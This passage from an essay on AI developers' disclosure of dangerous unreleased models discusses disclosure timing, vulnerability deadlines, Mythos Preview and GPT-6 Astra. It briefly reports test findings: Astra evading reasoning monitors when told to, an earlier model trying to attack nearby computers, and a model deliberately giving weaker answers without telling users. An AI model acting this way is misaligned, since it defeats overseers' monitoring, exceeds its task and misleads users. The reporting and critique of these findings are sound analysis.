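| What does it hide from the public? | Home addresses and guards' routines | Safety problems, or the whole project |

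One entry in the last column doesn't prove bad intent. For instance, a company might need a photograph taken at a lawful protest if someone there had threatened an employee. Several entries are harder to excuse, particularly if the company refuses to discuss its rules.

Outsiders can see little of this, though journalists have learned a good deal from job advertisements and police records. A company that wants people to believe it is only protecting its staff could publish its criteria for tracking someone, along with how many people it tracked each year, how many it reported to police and how many of those were charged. It could also let an independent reviewer read a sample of the files. If the company had tracked 500 people and reported only three, the reviewer could find out what some of the other 497 had done.

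## Choosing the date and carrying out the disclosure

A developer with a good reason to keep a model secret still has to decide when to announce it. It can name a date in advance, wait for a condition such as the end of its safety tests, or respond to an event such as a leak or a rival's announcement. Each has a different weakness, so a sensible plan uses all three.

### A date, a condition or an event

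A fixed date is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, and it commits the developer before the developer knows how tempting a delay will be. But the developer chooses the date when it knows least about the model, so its defences may be ready weeks late or long before the date.

A company can promise to disclose once a condition is met, which ties the timing to the reason for secrecy. If it hides a model because criminals could use it to attack software, it makes sense to wait until people have repaired the software. But repairs can take far longer than expected. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had told 680 open-source projects about 5,087 flaws in their code and knew of patches for only 629 of those flaws, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). If it had promised to keep Mythos Preview secret until programmers had fixed them all, it would still have been waiting on that date.

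Someone also has to judge whether the developer has met the condition. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the early training of the company's next model from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him saying he could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". His decision was about training, but a condition for disclosure could be just as vague, and an inspector could not check whether Amodei was satisfied. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company was using the time partly to set up computing systems that protect model weights better. An inspector could check whether those systems were running.

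A developer that waits for an event before disclosing lets someone else choose the date, or may never disclose. On 18 September 2026, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google made the report after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It is unclear when Google would have told the public without that inquiry.

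Rumours can also force an announcement. In November 2026, cryptographers heard after a workshop at MIT that Anthropic's unreleased models had found a new way to attack lattice-based encryption, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Many of them then appeared online as members of a "Cryptographic Incident Review Group", without explaining what the incident was. People speculated that AI companies could break modern encryption, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic published the work on 30 November. The attack posed no practical threat because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

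Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Anthropic could reply that it first had to test whether the method could become a practical attack. That would justify withholding the method, but a short public statement that a review was under way might have prevented some of the alarm.

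After a rival's announcement or a leak, a developer should review each of its secrets but not automatically disclose them all, because any safeguards it had not finished are still incomplete.

### Why software researchers set deadlines

For decades, security researchers have had to choose when to disclose software flaws. They usually warn the software's maker before publishing, and the maker can nearly always benefit from more time. If the researcher keeps granting extensions, the flaw may stay secret for years while customers go on using unsafe software. Many researchers therefore set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish when it expires even if no patch exists.

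The deadline makes publication the default. The researcher will publish the flaw unless the maker gives a good reason to wait, so the maker has to start work at once. Without a deadline, the flaw would stay secret until someone decided to publish it.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws, used to give customers extra time to install a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a maker patched a flaw on day 47, the team waited until day 77 to publish the details. If there was no patch, the team usually published on day 90, though the maker could ask for another 14 days if a patch was nearly ready.

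AI has made these periods look too long. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced in November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, regardless of when the patch appeared. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Attackers with AI models are more likely to find the same flaw, and once a patch is out, they can use it to work out an exploit almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

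Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons for cutting the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company will still wait 30 days after a patch appears before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich thinks such a wait no longer means much and can create a false sense of secrecy. She also opposes setting deadlines by severity, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

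Software makers told Project Zero that abruptly shortening its deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They might also rush to fix flaws with a deadline and neglect worse ones without one, or stop trying if the deadline was impossible, so the team is shortening it in steps. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects even this to exhaust the people who maintain software, who will eventually "burn out and give up".

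Most policies therefore allow exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets the company add 14 days if the maker is making progress. The target falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maker doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator but will still publish on time.

Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadlines. In November it admitted that it had reported some serious flaws more than 90 days earlier but still had not published them, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. From a list of findings that Anthropic had put online, the security company VulnCheck had already noticed that ten were overdue and 168 more were due in the following month.

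### How an AI developer could use a deadline

An AI developer can't simply copy this arrangement, because with software the researcher holds the maker to the deadline. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model is both researcher and maker. It can give itself as many extensions as it likes, so somebody outside the company has to know the date.

A policy that Project Zero tried in 2025 suggests how this could work. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the product's name, the date of the report and the date the deadline expired, but no technical details until the deadline. Similarly, within a week of starting to use an unusually capable model, an AI developer could tell a regulator in confidence that the model exists and give the latest date by which it will announce the model.

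The company could announce the model earlier if its defences were ready. It would have to make a statement immediately if there were a leak, and it would need the regulator's written agreement to postpone the date. If the company missed the date without permission, the regulator could publish the notice itself. No law currently requires this, but a company could promise it in its safety framework.

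### An illustrative calculation

A developer can justify waiting another month to disclose if waiting prevents more harm than it is expected to cause. The expected harm is the harm from losing a month of outside scrutiny, plus the chance of a leak multiplied by the extra harm a leak would do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that announcing a model today would cause 100 units of harm, mostly because attackers would learn what to look for. Defenders' private work reduces this harm by 30 per cent a month. Each month without outside scrutiny causes 5 units of harm. The chance of a leak is 10 per cent a month, and a leak would do 60 units more harm than a planned announcement. The expected harm from waiting a month is therefore 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 units. If the chance of a leak were 25 per cent, it would be 5 + 0.25 × 60 = 20 units.

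| Month | Harm from announcing at the start of the month | Harm avoided by waiting until the end | Wait if the leak risk is 10% (cost 11)? | Wait if the leak risk is 25% (cost 20)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 70 | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 49 | 14.7 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 34.3 | 10.3 | No | No |

The developer should disclose after three months if the leak risk is 10 per cent and after two if it is 25 per cent. A developer that starts to doubt its security should therefore bring the announcement forward. Faster defence also reduces the harm, even when it doesn't change the best date. If the harm fell by half each month, the developer would still wait three months at a 10 per cent leak risk, but the announcement would cause 12.5 units of harm instead of 34.3.

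The best waiting time depends heavily on details that nobody knows well. The example assumes that the extra harm from a leak stays at 60 units, but better defences would probably reduce it too. If it also fell by 30 per cent a month, the developer should wait five months at the lower leak risk and four at the higher one.

### What the calculation leaves out

Delaying disclosure reduces the harm only if someone uses the time to prepare. Waiting achieves very little if a company keeps its model secret from the people who could repair vulnerable software. The company has to tell some defenders early or have another way to make the announcement safer.

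The calculation also adds together losses that fall on different people. The public loses the scrutiny, and users of the vulnerable software suffer most of the harm from a leak, but the company chooses the date. Suppose the company counts the full benefit of waiting, ignores the lost scrutiny and bears only 20 of the 60 units of harm from a leak. At a leak risk of 10 per cent, its expected loss is then 2 units a month, and it will wait eight months instead of three. It could do this without lying about any of the numbers. The people who would bear the other losses, or a regulator acting for them, should therefore have a say in the estimates.

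The calculation omits several other effects. During the delay, the model may do damage inside the company, or a rival may release something similar without safeguards. Customers also have to wait for a product that may help them. If the project emulates a person's brain, that person may have nobody outside the project to protect them until the announcement. If this added 15 units to the monthly harm, the total at the lower leak risk would be 26, and the project should disclose after one month.

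Nobody can measure these quantities accurately, so the calculation can't produce a date that everyone must accept, but it can help show why people disagree. For example, a company and its critics may find that they agree about the danger from attackers but disagree widely about the value of public scrutiny.

### GPT-2 in 2019

A developer can disclose that a model exists well before it lets people use it. In its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI released the smallest version with the announcement in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November.

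OpenAI alone decided to delay the full release of GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Some people thought the delay was a publicity stunt. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless but says the worry was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what people would do with such a system.

The harmless outcome of GPT-2's release made later warnings easier to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview seven years later, people on Reddit brought up GPT-2 while arguing over whether the danger was real or hype.

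### Claude Mythos Preview

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff began using an early version |
| 26 March | A leak revealed the model, and Anthropic confirmed that it existed |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and gave access to roughly 50 partners |
| 2 June | Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners |

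The leak may have brought the announcement forward, but Anthropic had already drafted one, so the company was not planning to hide the model for long.

Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. It said it did so because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Thezvi supported the decision but found it alarming that the policy had not covered the danger. He concluded that the public was relying on the company's common sense rather than its rules.

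Under Project Glasswing, the partners were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for using the model. One commenter on Hacker News pointed out that hundreds of millions of devices can't easily receive updates, so even a long delay by Anthropic would hardly reduce the danger to them.

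Others complained that the programme was too closed. At first, partners had to keep their findings confidential, a rule that Tech Brew reports they had asked for. Anthropic later let them share more. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that financial regulators had privately pressed for this change because the programme excluded most of them.

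The timing of the public release is harder to understand. On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need strong safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes the company's Dianne Na Penn as saying the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

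The two statements may be compatible. Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology and usually passes them to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything Mythos could do. Penn also admitted that Fable 5 would block some harmless requests at first. Anthropic may have decided that a crude safeguard was good enough, although on 2 June it had said safeguards needed to be strong and precise.

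But the company had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. There is no evidence that this affected the date. Anthropic could have made the suspicion easier to dismiss by publishing in April the test results Fable 5 would have to achieve. Outsiders could then have checked whether the model had met those requirements or the company had changed them.

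### GPT-6 Astra

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI warned that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra and slowed the model's development |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions, which it had held back to improve security |
| 1 September | OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity and described its plans for access |
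| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing the model |

OpenAI warned the public before it had finished its assessment. Its rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so this decision had a basis in policy, unlike the Mythos decision. OpenAI still judged for itself whether it had met those rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

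By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the results that persuaded the company it could release the model anyway. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for harmful help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test tempted models to attack nearby computers instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did.

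The general version had extra restrictions. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* describes this as a drawback for agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems before attackers use AI against them.

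Anthropic gave defenders nine weeks with Mythos Preview before it released a similar model to the public. OpenAI gave the public 27 days' warning about Astra, but didn't mention access for outside defenders during that time in its announcements. A warning lets people review their security and prepare staff, but they can't use it to find the flaws the model would find.

The 1 September announcement also left out problems with one of the safeguards it listed, monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in some tests the model could evade the monitors when told to try. OpenAI kept its promise to give more details at launch. But these findings affect how much readers should trust one of the main safeguards, so they belonged in the first announcement, when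 outsiders still had time to question the release.

### Whether warnings are marketing

While Mythos was still available only to partners, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million to customers it chooses. He also thought fear was an effective way to argue that only one trustworthy group should control AI. Some Reddit users suspected that Anthropic had limited access because the model was very expensive to run or not much good at anything else.

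Announcements that sound dangerous can help a company's reputation. Before Mythos existed, Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that Anthropic's reports of hackers misusing its models had made the company look advanced and honest. She also cited research suggesting that scandals usually put customers off and that vague or repeated disclosures can make people sceptical.

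But a warning that works as good marketing can still be true. Much of the early evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic, though some of it was easy to check. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and programmers have since patched the flaw. Thezvi argued that large technology companies would not have joined the project if the claims were false, and that deceiving people would quickly have backfired. By June, Anthropic reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is good evidence that the model's hacking ability was real, but it doesn't show that every claim was accurate or that the company had no commercial motive.

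Altman's comparison is also only partly accurate. Anthropic gave its partners credits rather than charging them $100 million, although free credits are a common way to win customers. Later in the year, Altman's own company, OpenAI, announced a dangerous model and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for selected users. Anyone who accepts his argument should therefore be equally suspicious of OpenAI, though this doesn't prove he was wrong about Anthropic.

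Readers can judge an announcement without knowing the company's motives. They can ask whether outsiders have tested the main claims, whether the company has published unflattering results about its product, and whether it gave defenders something they could use. OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor is more convincing than a statement that the model is frighteningly powerful, because the admission gives customers a reason to hesitate.

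### Who should hear first

A developer should first tell the people who need time to prevent harm. If its model has found a flaw in someone's software, it should tell the software's maintainers first. If the model could help attackers in many fields, the government and the operators of important systems may also need an early warning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic did something similar with its work on encryption. The company gave drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government, then published the main papers in full so that anyone could test them.

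A typical order might be:

- the regulator, and anyone who must repair a flaw or defend a system
- people whom the announcement could personally endanger, such as staff it will name
- the rest of the staff, shortly before the public
- the public, including journalists, competitors and critics, all at the same time

An emulation project should add the emulated person, the donor's representatives and the welfare reviewers to the people it tells first. They should have a chance to object while the project can still change what it publishes.

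Early notice can cause a leak, so it should come no earlier than people need it. At the illustrative leak rate of 1 per cent per person per year, telling 1,000 people two weeks early carries a 32 per cent chance of a leak, while telling them two days early carries a 5 per cent chance. Maintainers may need the two weeks to write a patch, but partners who only want to prepare a press release don't need that long.

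The developer should also not give early notice as a favour. OpenAI gave its August warning to Axios first, which is common practice in business but does not improve safety. Friendly journalists may be less likely to ask difficult questions, and critics who hear later have less influence on the first reports. If a company lets reporters see a system card in advance under an embargo, it should offer the same access to some independent experts who have criticised it.

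### What the announcement should contain

The announcement should let a reader work out what has changed and what to do about it. It should explain:

- what the system can do, and how the developer knows
- when the developer first used it, and who has access now
- which risks remain, including results that count against the developer's safeguards
- what the developer is withholding, why, and when it will review that decision
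- who made the decision, and how people can report a problem or object

Disclosing a practice in a long document may not be enough if people can't see when it affects them. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 was designed to give weaker answers to some requests without telling the user. Anthropic had described this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or indicate that it won't. Keeping the exact trigger secret might make the restriction harder to evade, but a researcher who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor may rely on it.

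Developers should expect to make mistakes and correct them openly. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos system card, it added a list of corrections. For example, the card had attributed a quotation to the wrong model and included outdated findings from an outside organisation. A dated list lets readers see what changed, and they might suspect other changes if they found a correction that hadn't been announced.

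### The Smyth Report

The American government had a public account ready when it revealed the atomic bomb. In 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the physicist Henry Smyth to write a history of the work. President Truman approved its release on 9 August 1945, and the Smyth Report appeared on 12 August, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Smyth explained the physics of the bomb, the main methods of producing its materials and how the project had grown. He left out the details of the bomb's design, including implosion, the technique that set off the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Groves wanted the report partly to show scientists that they could now discuss what was in it but nothing more. Smyth also wanted citizens to know enough to take part in decisions about atomic energy.

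Some people thought he had told the Soviet Union too much. Soviet scientists translated the report and learned which production methods had worked, which probably saved them some effort. But the bombings had already revealed the most important fact, that a bomb was possible, and Soviet spies had obtained secrets that the report left out.

An AI developer can prepare in the same way, by taking the brief statement it keeps ready in case of a leak and expanding it into a full public account. It can decide what to leave out before it is rushed by a deadline, and update the draft as the model changes.

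An AI company shouldn't copy the timing of the Smyth Report, which was published days after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The report's readers could discuss how to control atomic weapons in future, but they had no say in whether to build the first ones or drop them on cities. A company that publishes an excellent system card on the day it releases a model to everyone is likewise telling people about a decision it has already made. If it wants their objections to count, it has to publish the main findings while it can still delay the release.
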